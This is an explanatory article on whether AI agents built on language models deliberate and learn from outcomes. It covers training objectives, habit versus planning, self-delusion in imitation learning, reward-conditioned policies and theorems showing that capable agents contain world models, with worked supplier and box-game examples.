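# Whether AI systems deliberate over their choices and learn from the outcomes

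## What would count as deliberating and learning from a choice?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce more text. Companies also use these models as agents that write software, search the web or place orders over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes substantial progress in how reliably agents complete longer tasks with less human oversight.

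An AI agent may choose one supplier over another, or one repair to a faulty program over another, and it often receives a report of how things turned out. Researchers disagree about what happens in the model when it chooses. One view is that it deliberates, meaning that it represents several options, evaluates their consequences, and takes one of them because of that evaluation. Another view is that it continues a text in the way such texts usually continue, and only appears to weigh options because it was trained on human writing. Either process could lead to the same order to the same supplier, so a single sensible choice is weak evidence for one view over the other.

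### From predicting text to acting

To train a model by next-token prediction, developers first split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (Boris the Brave, 2026) illustrates the procedure with the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". The sentence yields a series of pairs, such as "The" with "cat" as the correct continuation, and "The cat" with "sat". For each pair, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable, and it does this tens of trillions of times.

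In the notation of *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, x_K) = ∏ₖ p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Training minimises a loss, the sum of −log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) over all the tokens in the training text. A correct token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of 0.1.

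Generating text works differently, because there is no correct answer to compare with. The software gives the model the text so far, draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

A model with only this training responds oddly in conversation. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old and weak model without any further training. GPT-2 continued the words as if they began a sentence, and described an invented president who had resigned in disgrace. Developers therefore train the model further, first on examples of instructions and fitting replies, and then with reinforcement learning. Here the model writes a whole response, a person or an automatic checker scores it, and the training program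 makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The response no longer has to match anything a person wrote. Reinforcement learning theory treats the resulting model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. This began in 2022 as a prompting technique. Models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt contained worked examples, or just a request to think step by step. OpenAI's o1 model made the practice automatic in 2024 (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes how such training works in DeepSeek's R1. The model writes reasoning text and then an answer, a checker verifies the answer, and training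 adjusts the weights to make sequences with correct answers more likely. The procedure typically doesn't check the intermediate steps. However, each token in the chain becomes input for the tokens after it, so a longer chain means more computation before the model answers or acts.

An agent also needs software around the model, which engineers call the harness. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, defines a coding agent as the model plus everything people build around it. The harness gives the model a description of the situation, and the model writes a request, for example to search the web or place an order. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. It also keeps state between steps, as the United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* points out, so what an agent remembers depends partly on its engineers'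 decisions.

### What "it only predicts the next token" leaves open

Whether a language model deliberates depends on the computation that leads from its input to its output. Neither its training objective nor the form of its output settles what that computation is. People often dismiss the idea that these systems deliberate by saying that a language model only predicts the next token, but this can refer to the training objective, the form of the output, or the computation.

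The remark that language models just predict the next token no longer describes the training objective once reinforcement learning has begun. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare the case to Play-Doh, which its makers first sold as a wallpaper cleaner and later reworked into a toy. They think a thing can acquire a new function when its makers optimise it for a new use, and developers do optimise language models for answering questions and giving advice. A reader commenting on Piper's article objected that further training merely shifts the distribution of predictions, so every language model remains a next-token predictor. The reader is right about the form of the output.

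Producing output one token at a time does little to rule out planning, though. Boris the Brave compares it to a car journey. An observer sees the driver make one turn at a time, but the driver may have chosen the destination and route before setting off. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also cites a mathematical result that next-token predictors can approximate any efficiently computable function, including efficient planning methods.

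That theorem is about what a predictor could compute, but training may not produce a predictor that does so. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives an example of a predictor that fails at a planning task even after training on many samples of it. The paper attributes the failure to training rather than to generation, because during training the model always sees the correct preceding text and can learn to rely on it instead of working out the plan. The training objective therefore neither rules out planning nor guarantees it, so researchers have to examine the trained system to find out whether it plans.

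In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the essayist Scott Alexander argues that how a model was trained does not settle how it works internally. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training on prediction can produce a model whose internal workings consist of something else, probably a world model, meaning information from which one could predict how the environment will behave. He cites research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model encodes quantities such as the position in the current line along spirals in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the spirals. The phrase "next-token prediction" does not describe this mechanism, but the mechanism is closer to counting than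 to deliberating. The analogy with evolution is also limited, since evolution produced reflexes as well as plans. Alexander's argument answers the objection that a next-token predictor cannot deliberate, but it gives no evidence that AI systems do.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, is the sceptic in Quanta Magazine's account. He accepts that the models achieve remarkable things, including solving a famous open problem in geometry in May 2026. His working hypothesis is that they do so by "approximate retrieval", a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this hypothesis, the reasoning text adds words to the input that make a good answer more likely, much as a person may mumble to jog their memory, and those words need not describe any actual reasoning. In support, Kambhampati and colleagues trained small models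 to solve mazes and found that they stayed accurate even when the reasoning text in their training data belonged to other mazes.

The maze models are far smaller than commercial systems, and the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that negative findings on smaller models may not carry over to the newest ones. The more important limit for the question of deliberation is that Kambhampati and colleagues address only whether people can read the reasoning text as a meaningful account of how the model reached its answer. Even if they are right, the network might still compare options in its internal activations in ways the text doesn't show.

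### Habit and planning

Psychologists who study animals have long had a similar problem, because they cannot ask a rat why it presses a lever. Instead, they change the value of the outcome and watch what the rat does. Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, describe the standard case. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then feeds it until it is full. If the rat's behaviour is goal-directed, it links the lever to food and food to its current value, which is now low, so pressing immediately loses its value. If the behaviour is a habit, pressing retains the value it acquired while the rat was hungry, and the rat keeps pressing. The lever delivers no food during the test, so the rat cannot learn the new value by eating.

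Reinforcement learning theory turns this contrast into one between two kinds of computation, model-free and model-based control. ("Model" here means an agent's model of its environment and has nothing to do with language models.) A model-free agent stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s and corrects it after each experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

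Here r is the reward received, s′ the situation that followed, a′ any action available there, γ a discount on later rewards, and η the speed of learning. The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it got. After the update, the agent keeps only the new number, with no record of how the action led to the reward. A model-based agent does keep such a record. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) explains that this kind of agent uses what it knows about the effects of actions to build a tree of possible futures, adds up the worth of the outcomes along each branch, and takes the action that leads into the best one. The computation required grows quickly as the tree gets deeper, but the agent can adapt as soon as it learns that something has changed, whereas a model-free agent has to experience the consequences first.

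Suppose an agent that buys parts for a factory needs one within ten days. A fast supplier delivers in three days 70% of the time and in 21 days the other 30%. A slow supplier always delivers in eight days but charges 1,000 dollars more. Each day past the deadline costs the factory 500 dollars, so the fast supplier's expected delay cost is 0.3 × 11 × 500 = 1,650 dollars. That is more than the 1,000 dollars it saves, so the slow supplier is the better choice. If the factory then finds a stopgap that cuts the cost of delay to 200 dollars a day, the expected delay cost drops to 660 dollars and the fast supplier becomes the better choice. An agent that plans should switch when told of the new delay cost, while one that buys from the slow supplier out of habit will keep doing so until it learns from experience that the fast supplier is now better.

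Daw and colleagues devised a second experiment, for human subjects, that distinguishes model-free from model-based learning by how each assigns credit. Suppose the slow supplier runs out of stock and, just this once, passes the order to the fast supplier, whose van arrives in three days. A model-free learner credits the slow supplier, because it ordered from that supplier before the good result. A model-based learner credits the fast supplier, because it knows whose van it was. People in the experiment showed a mixture of both patterns, in proportions that varied widely from person to person. Dolan and Dayan, who review the experiment, treat the two kinds of control as ends of a spectrum.

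The results of these tests are harder to interpret for language models. Their training text may contain so many purchasing problems that a stored rule covers both high and low delay costs. A correct switch would then look the same whether the model applied that rule or worked out the answer afresh. Unfamiliar problems are therefore more informative than textbook ones.

Developers commonly train reasoning models with model-free reinforcement learning, but the resulting policy need not be a habit. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) define thinking as steps that earn no reward and change nothing in the outside world, but lead the agent to act better afterwards. They prove that an idealised model-free learner adopts such a step only where its existing policy already does better after the step than before it. Model-free training can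 therefore produce thinking in this sense, provided that the starting policy already contains a better behaviour to switch to. In a language model, earlier training on text may have supplied that behaviour.

### Five tests

Rangel and colleagues divide a value-based choice into five computations: representing the problem, valuing the possible actions, selecting one, evaluating the outcome, and learning from it. For AI agents it helps to split the representation of the problem in two, because a model can describe a situation correctly and still consider only one answer. Evaluating the outcome and learning from it can form a single test, since both show themselves in what the agent does next. In the supplier case the tests look like this:

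1. The agent represents its situation. The deadline, the cost of delay and the suppliers' records are present in the model in a form that affects what it does. If the deadline moves to day 30, even the fast supplier's worst delivery is in time, and the order should change.
2. It represents more than one option. Both suppliers and their likely deliveries figure in the computation. An agent that names the slow supplier only because business writing tends to praise reliability fails here, although its answer is correct.
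3. It values the consequences. Something in the model does the work of setting 1,650 dollars of expected delay against 1,000 dollars of savings, though it need not be a sum in dollars.
4. The valuation settles the action. If researchers reach into the model and raise the value that it gives to the fast supplier, the order should follow. If the order stays the same, the valuation was idle, as it also would be if the model wrote out its pros and cons after the choice had already fallen.
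5. It acts differently after seeing the result. With delay at 200 dollars a day, the fast supplier remains the better choice until the chance of a late delivery exceeds about 45 per cent. One late part need not change the next order, but a run of them should, and the same agent should stay with the fast supplier if the parts arrive on time.

Rangel and colleagues warn that their categories are not rigid, and that nobody knows whether brains finish valuing options before they start selecting one. An AI system could likewise pass the tests without going through distinct stages in order. In this example, a spreadsheet with the right formula would pass every test but the last, because someone else has already found the options and the costs. The tests are harder to pass when the agent has to find these itself.

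### Where a lesson can be stored

A model can pass the last test through a change in its weights or in its context, the text it receives as input. Training changes the weights, so a model trained on thousands of simulated orders may favour reliable suppliers from its first day at the factory, before it has seen any of this factory's deliveries. Once the model is at work, its weights normally stay fixed. A notice that the part arrived on day 21 then affects the next order only because it is in the context, which is lost when the session ends.

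To last longer, the lesson has to be stored somewhere else. The agent can save a note about the late delivery in a file, and the harness can add the note to the prompt a month later. Cloudflare's developer documentation lists memory among the things a harness usually uses to build the prompt. Someone can check whether the lesson was stored only in the file by deleting the file and repeating the order. Developers can also use the record of past orders for further training, which puts the lesson into the weights so that it no longer depends on the file.

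## How does choosing an action differ from predicting one?

The simplest way to turn a predictor into an agent is to have it predict what an expert would do next and then carry out the prediction. A model that predicts a grandmaster's moves can play chess this way, and a model trained on a skilled buyer's records could place a factory's orders. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that even a perfect predictor of an expert can act worse than the expert when the expert knows something that the records leave out.

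### The prize and the frog

Their example has two closed boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. The prize is in box θ, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The player opens box a and finds o, which is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. An expert learns where the prize is before each round and always opens the right box. A model then trains on a long record of these rounds, which shows the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert learned beforehand.

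The model predicts as well as anyone could. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and is always right, because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

Now the model has to choose a box itself, without a tip. It still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the software picks one at random, say box 1, and adds the choice to the record. In the training data, every player who opened box 1 found a prize, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty. The true probability is 1/2, because the box was picked at random. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

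The mistake comes down to one factor in Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each value of θ in the light of the evidence. If the action counts as evidence, as it should when the expert is choosing, the rule reads

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

where the sum runs over both possible locations θ′ of the prize. The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert opens box a when the prize is in box θ, which is 1 if the numbers match and 0 if they don't. Before anyone has looked inside, the factors containing o drop out. If the choice was box 1, then θ = 1 gets 1/2 × 1 and θ = 2 gets 1/2 × 0, so all the probability lands on box 1.

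When the model makes the choice, P(a | θ) no longer describes how the choice came about. The random draw was equally likely to come out as box 1 wherever the prize was. Setting a variable from outside like this is an intervention, written do(a). Its probability is the same for every θ, so it cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction:

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

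Before the box is open, this formula leaves the probability of each location at 1/2. The probability of a prize is also 1/2, which is correct.

The two formulas also differ in what the model can learn from the outcome. Suppose it opens box 1 and finds the frog. With the intervention formula, θ = 1 gets 1/2 × 0 and θ = 2 gets 1/2 × 1, so the model learns that the prize is in box 2 and can open that box on a second try. If the model's choice counts as evidence, both locations get zero, because the frog rules out box 1 and the expert would never have opened box 1 with the prize in box 2. The fraction becomes 0/0, so the model can't learn from its mistake.

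Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. This holds only when the hidden fact comes before the action. If a friend watched the model choose a box and then put the prize in it, the choice would be excellent evidence of where the prize was. The record of choices and prizes would look the same whether the prize was placed before or after the choice, so a model also needs information about what causes what to determine whether to treat its choices as evidence.

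### Acting on a guess and learning from the result

Treating actions as interventions also gives the agent a way to choose. The agent draws a value of θ according to its current probabilities and does what the expert would do if that value were true. It then updates its probabilities from the result alone and draws again. This is Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among uncertain options. Ortega and colleagues derive it from the requirement that an imitator not count its own actions as evidence, though people often treat it as a rule of thumb. While the agent is unsure, it draws different values and so tries different actions. As results come in, the draws increasingly agree, and under broad conditions the agent's policy converges on the expert's.

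One experiment tested two kinds of imitator on a simulated slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert they imitate knows which lever is best, but pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three runs of twenty pulls, the imitator that counted its own pulls as evidence found the best lever once and settled on a wrong one twice. The imitator that treated its pulls as interventions tried more levers early on, and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three runs.

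Three runs are very few, but the formulas show why they came out this way. Each lever starts with a 20% chance of being the best. After one pull, the chance that the lever just pulled is the best one becomes:

| Result of the pull | Pull counted as evidence | Pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | 82% | 43% |
| It does not pay | 33% | 8% |

A pull that pays nothing should lower the probability that the lever is the best one. But if the imitator counts its own pull as evidence, as if the expert had made it, that probability rises from 20% to 33%. The expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best one, so the pull multiplies the odds by six, while the missing payout only divides them by three. The imitator is then likely to pull the same lever again, and another failure raises the probability further.

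More informative payouts can break the loop. If the best lever paid 95% of the time and the others 5%, a single failure would divide the odds by 19 and outweigh the factor of six. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied the expert's error rate and the noise in the feedback on a similar five-lever problem, and let the imitators act for 2,000 steps. They found an abrupt change between escaping the loop and staying in it. In some settings, imitators that treated their past pulls as the expert's did as well as the expert. In others, they repeated their first random pull to the end and were right in only one episode out of five. Imitators that treated their pulls as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

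### When the delusion goes away

The delusion depends on a hidden factor, so it disappears if the agent can observe that factor. If someone tells the model where the prize is, its choice of box provides no further information about the location, and both formulas give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues accept that in many practical domains the observations are informative enough to make the difference negligible. For instance, a coding agent that can open a file doesn't need to infer the file's contents from its own earlier remarks about them.

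*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that has to say who wrote a research paper. The model is unsure and happens to pick the name Maxwell. The people who wrote its training text usually had a reason when they named an author, partly because they knew things the model cannot access. So once "Maxwell" is in the context, the model treats its guess as a fact and repeats it in what it writes next.

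A larger model or more recordings of experts would not solve this, because the model may already predict the experts perfectly. The recordings contain no cases in which the model itself chose. Ortega and colleagues propose that the model should act during training while an expert who knows θ shows the action the expert would have taken in the same situation. Training then moves the model towards the expert's choice, but the episode continues from the model's own action. This method requires an expert to be available during training, and Ortega and colleagues regard learning the same thing from a fixed set of recordings as an open problem.

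Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no expert, which is to train the model on the results of its own actions. Their game is a padlock with 15 switches, and the player flips one switch at a time until the settings match a secret code. Ten settings are the same in every game and five vary. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, first learned from the games of experts who knew the whole code. It therefore predicted that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches, even though it was guessing. The researchers then trained it on its own games, including the failures, which corrected this overconfidence. The gap between its predicted chance of success and the true chance, measured as a KL divergence (zero when the two agree), fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training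 could not reveal the five unknown settings.

Reinforcement learning also trains a language model on its own actions, so self-delusion should be weaker in current models than in pure predictors. But the problem can return if the training signal comes from a teacher that has information the model lacks. In on-policy self-distillation, a model attempts a problem and is then guided token by token by a copy of itself that has the worked solution in its context. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that models taught this way wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when they had received only the question. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, cites an experiment in which such teaching reduced reasoning models' performance by up to 17% in relative terms.

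The review also describes an "imitation gap", where a learner does badly because it copies a teacher who acts on information the learner lacks. Suppose the players in the box game can pay a small fee to look inside a box before they choose. The expert never pays, because it already knows where the prize is. An imitator therefore never pays either, even though looking first would be its best move. It would still never pay if it treated its own actions as interventions.

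### Signs of self-delusion in language models

A chatbot's context contains both the user's words and the model's own earlier words as tokens. Ortega and colleagues argue that the user's words are observations and the model's are interventions, and that a model that does not distinguish them will wrongly treat its own words as evidence about the world. Tests on recent language models partly support this argument.

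In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, and then asked again. The second time, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. In some trials it also received advice, supposedly from another model. Seeing its first answer gave the model no new information about the city, but it raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Without advice, it never changed an answer it could see. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to stick with visible answers.

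This resembles the mistake with the boxes, but the mechanism may be different. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. An imitator that could not tell its own text from other people's would have been swayed in both cases. Gemma responded to the difference, but in the wrong direction, since only another model's answer could have given it new information. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a tendency towards self-consistency.

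They also asked Gemma which of two numbers is even, a question it could easily check, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases. This fits the theory's prediction that an agent's own words matter less when the right answer is obvious.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested much longer sequences in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. On each turn, the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then checked whether the model added correctly on turn 100, given the total it started from. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after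 a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. In ordinary text, past mistakes suggest that the writer is careless and will make more of them, even though they have no bearing on what two numbers add up to. The hidden factor here would be the writer's competence.

Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than continue the text. Alternatively, the models may work on each turn afresh because the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing earlier history also helped models without a reasoning mode, which supports the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

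Reasoning text can also mislead the model that writes it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers stopped agents at 240 points while they were reasoning about a move on a grid. The researchers inserted a sentence, in the agent's own voice, saying that it had looked at the grid again and that its second-choice move was correct. The agent had not looked again, but the sentence still shifted its preference towards that move, though less so later in the reasoning. Comparison with a neutral sentence indicated that the content caused the shift, rather than the added length. The agents were thus acting on an observation they had never made, as the imitator does with the boxes. However, the researchers recorded the preferred move straight after the inserted sentence, so the agents had no chance to check it by reasoning further.

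### Asking for a high score

Another way to get actions from a predictor is to have it predict which action would go with a high reward. The best-known system of this kind is Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, it trains on records that list, for each step, the total reward still to come, the situation and the action. To use it, an operator enters a high number as the reward to come, and the agent takes whatever action the model predicts, without estimating the value of each action.

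Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. In 1,000 recorded rounds, players took each action half the time, so the records contain 500 safe rounds that paid 5, about 50 risky rounds that paid 10, and about 450 risky rounds that paid nothing. An operator who wants the best result asks the model for a payoff of 10. Every round that paid 10 contains the risky action, so the model predicts the risky action with certainty. The risky action earns an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1 per round, while the safe action earns 5.

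The model has correctly predicted which action goes with a score of 10, but the operator needed to know what score to expect from each action, which is a question about do(a). More records would not help, because the risky action would still account for all the tens. Ortega and colleagues also class this as self-delusion, because the model treats the 10 the operator chose as a fact about the round and infers that the gamble succeeded.

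Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, trained such a model on a similar gamble in which the safe action always earned 1 point. Its best average was −0.02, while a method that estimates the value of actions earned the full point. They prove that such a model can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a player reached it gives no information about how chance events turned out. Every goal meets this condition in a world without chance. Most benchmarks in use at the time, including Atari games, were deterministic or nearly so, which hid the weakness.

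They fix this by changing the scores in the records. A neural network sorts the recorded rounds into groups that don't depend on luck, and each round then gets its group's average score. In the example above, all the risky rounds could form one group with a score of about 1 and all the safe rounds another with a score of 5, so asking the model for the highest score would now produce the safe action. In the game Connect Four, against an opponent that moves partly at random, the new scores raised the model's best result from 0.80 to 0.99 out of 1.

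Asking for a win can also make an agent too cautious, because the records reflect other players' skill. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player picks diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, and a player who starts with hearts wins half the time, whatever they pick next. Any other sequence loses. Of eight players who pick at random, on average one plays three diamonds and wins, and four start with hearts, of whom two win. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with hearts, so a model asked for a win starts with hearts two thirds of the time. It would do better to start with diamonds every time, because it would then pick two more diamonds and always win.

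Training the model on its own wins gradually corrects this. The probability that it starts with diamonds goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this training leads to an optimal policy in games that a player can only win or lose. The proof does not cover the gamble with the safe 5, where retraining on the rounds that returned 10 would reinforce only the risky action.

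Developers can also avoid the problem by having the model predict outcomes and using a separate rule to choose the action. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) takes this approach and cites an earlier comparison in which models trained to predict rewards did better than models trained to predict the best action.

### The one real choice on a path

In the box and gamble examples, the model predicts the records perfectly but still acts badly. In the planning task from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Bachmann and Nagarajan, the model never learns to predict the expert's choice, even though nothing is hidden and no luck is involved.

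In the puzzle, several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The input lists all the links between neighbouring points in random order and names the start (the centre) and the goal (the end of one path). The model must list the points from start to goal. Only the first step involves a choice, because every later point leads to only one other. The puzzle is easy to solve backwards, because a single chain of links leads from the goal to the centre.

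During training, the model sees the correct path so far, so it can predict every point after the first step by looking up the link that begins at the previous point, without regard to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the cheat, only the first step can still train it to look ahead. Working out that step takes a chain of lookups back from the goal, and one wrong lookup makes the result wrong, so the model gets no credit for a partly correct chain. With ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, there would be 100,000 combinations to search.

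They trained GPT-2 Large and smaller models on 200,000 of these puzzles until the models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models were right about as often as a random guess, which is 20% of the time with five paths. When the researchers placed a model on a randomly chosen path, it nearly always followed that path to the end, whether or not the goal was there. Models that learned to write the path backward from the goal did far better, and even small ones trained from scratch could solve the task.

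A more familiar criticism of next-token prediction is that errors build up over a long text. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. This criticism assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well. If it has, software that checks the output and backtracks might correct the plan. Such software would not help much in the path puzzle, because the model's first step is only a guess.

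Later work confirms that the training objective causes the failure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that a transformer can learn the backward solution after a simple change to the objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) added a task in which the model predicts the order of the coming tokens. The resulting model perfectly solved puzzles with five paths of length five, while models that predicted several tokens at once failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) added a task in which the network predicts its own next internal state, and reached close to 100% accuracy on every shape of puzzle it tried.

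These experiments train models on puzzles whose answer has to begin with the hard step. A language model with a chain of thought can first trace the links back from the goal, then copy out the path in the forward direction as its answer.

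## Do they hold a usable model of their environment?

An agent that treats its choices as interventions still has to know what they will cause. In the factory example, it needs to know that an order to the fast supplier arrives in three days 70% of the time. That knowledge would be part of its world model, a term researchers use loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that the term is applied to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model. Zhu also explains how next-token prediction could produce a world model. Some text describes an action and then its result, so learning to continue that text means learning to predict the results of actions.

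Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a world model. Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently just by acting and reacting to what it perceives. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, one can work out how its environment behaves from the agent's policy.

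### The theorem

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state, and it can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions.

The simplest goal is to reach a given state now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in a fixed order, and the depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in it. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

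The agent is a rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how developers built or trained it. They require only that it is competent, which means that for every goal of depth n or less,

P(the agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent reaches it)

The number δ, between 0 and 1, limits the agent's regret. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would reach a goal half the time, this agent must reach it at least 45% of the time.

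The theorem states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n above 1. The estimate gets better as the agent's regret falls or as it can handle deeper goals. For small δ and large n, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

### How choices reveal a probability

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose someone wants to find out from a buying agent's choices how often the fast supplier delivers in three days. They give it the goal of placing 100 orders with that supplier and having either at most k or more than k of them arrive in three days. The agent must first show which alternative it is pursuing by placing an extra order, which doesn't count towards the 100. It places this order with the fast supplier for "at most k" or the slow supplier for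 "more than k".

The agent can't make the supplier more punctual, so the opening move is its only real decision, and the best agent picks the more probable alternative. If the true probability is 70%, the chances are:

| k | At most k arrive in three days | More than k do | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 98% | more than k |
| 69 | 45% | 55% | more than k |
| 70 | 54% | 46% | at most k |
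| 80 | 99% | 1% | at most k |

The questioner repeats the question for each k from 0 upwards. The agent's choice flips at k = 70, which gives a probability of 70 out of 100.

An agent with some regret may pick the worse bet when the two are nearly equal. With δ = 0.5, it must still choose "more than k" up to k = 67 and "at most k" from k = 72 onward, so it first chooses "at most k" somewhere from 68 to 72. The general formula gives a looser bound. Each order uses two sub-goals, one for placing it and one for the result, and the opening move adds another, so 100 orders make a goal of depth n = 201. At that depth, with δ = 0.5, the formula allows an error of up to 6.5 percentage points.

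An agent may not model rare events at all. If an outcome has a probability of 1%, an agent with δ = 0.5 may bet from the start that it will not happen in 100 tries, which gives an estimated probability of zero. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent does not have to learn such rare transitions.

The result also doesn't cover agents that look only one step ahead. If the goal is just to get one part within three days, the agent needs to know only that the fast supplier is more likely to deliver in time than the slow one. It would choose the fast supplier whether that supplier's chance of delivering in time were 70% or 7%, so its choice doesn't reveal which is true. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one-step agent's policy can't be used to narrow down any transition probability. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so any choice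 is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

The researchers also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. The estimates were good on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. However, the researchers had built these agents around an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model, but not whether agents built without one would develop one.

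### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes an agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, but software usually samples a language model's output at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 1/2. If δ were 1/2 or more, an agent could meet the requirement without knowing anything about the supplier, because tossing a coin between the two bets gives it at least half the best possible chance of success. The guarantee is also looser for agents that randomise. With δ = 0.1 and 100 orders, it allows an error of 7.4 percentage points on the 70% transition, compared with 4.8 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

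For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes found simpler questions that also work. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, three successes in a row (34%) are more likely than one failure (30%), but four in a row (24%) are less likely. If the agent has no regret, we can tell from those two choices that the chance of success is between about 68% and 72%. With longer runs, the error shrinks as log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

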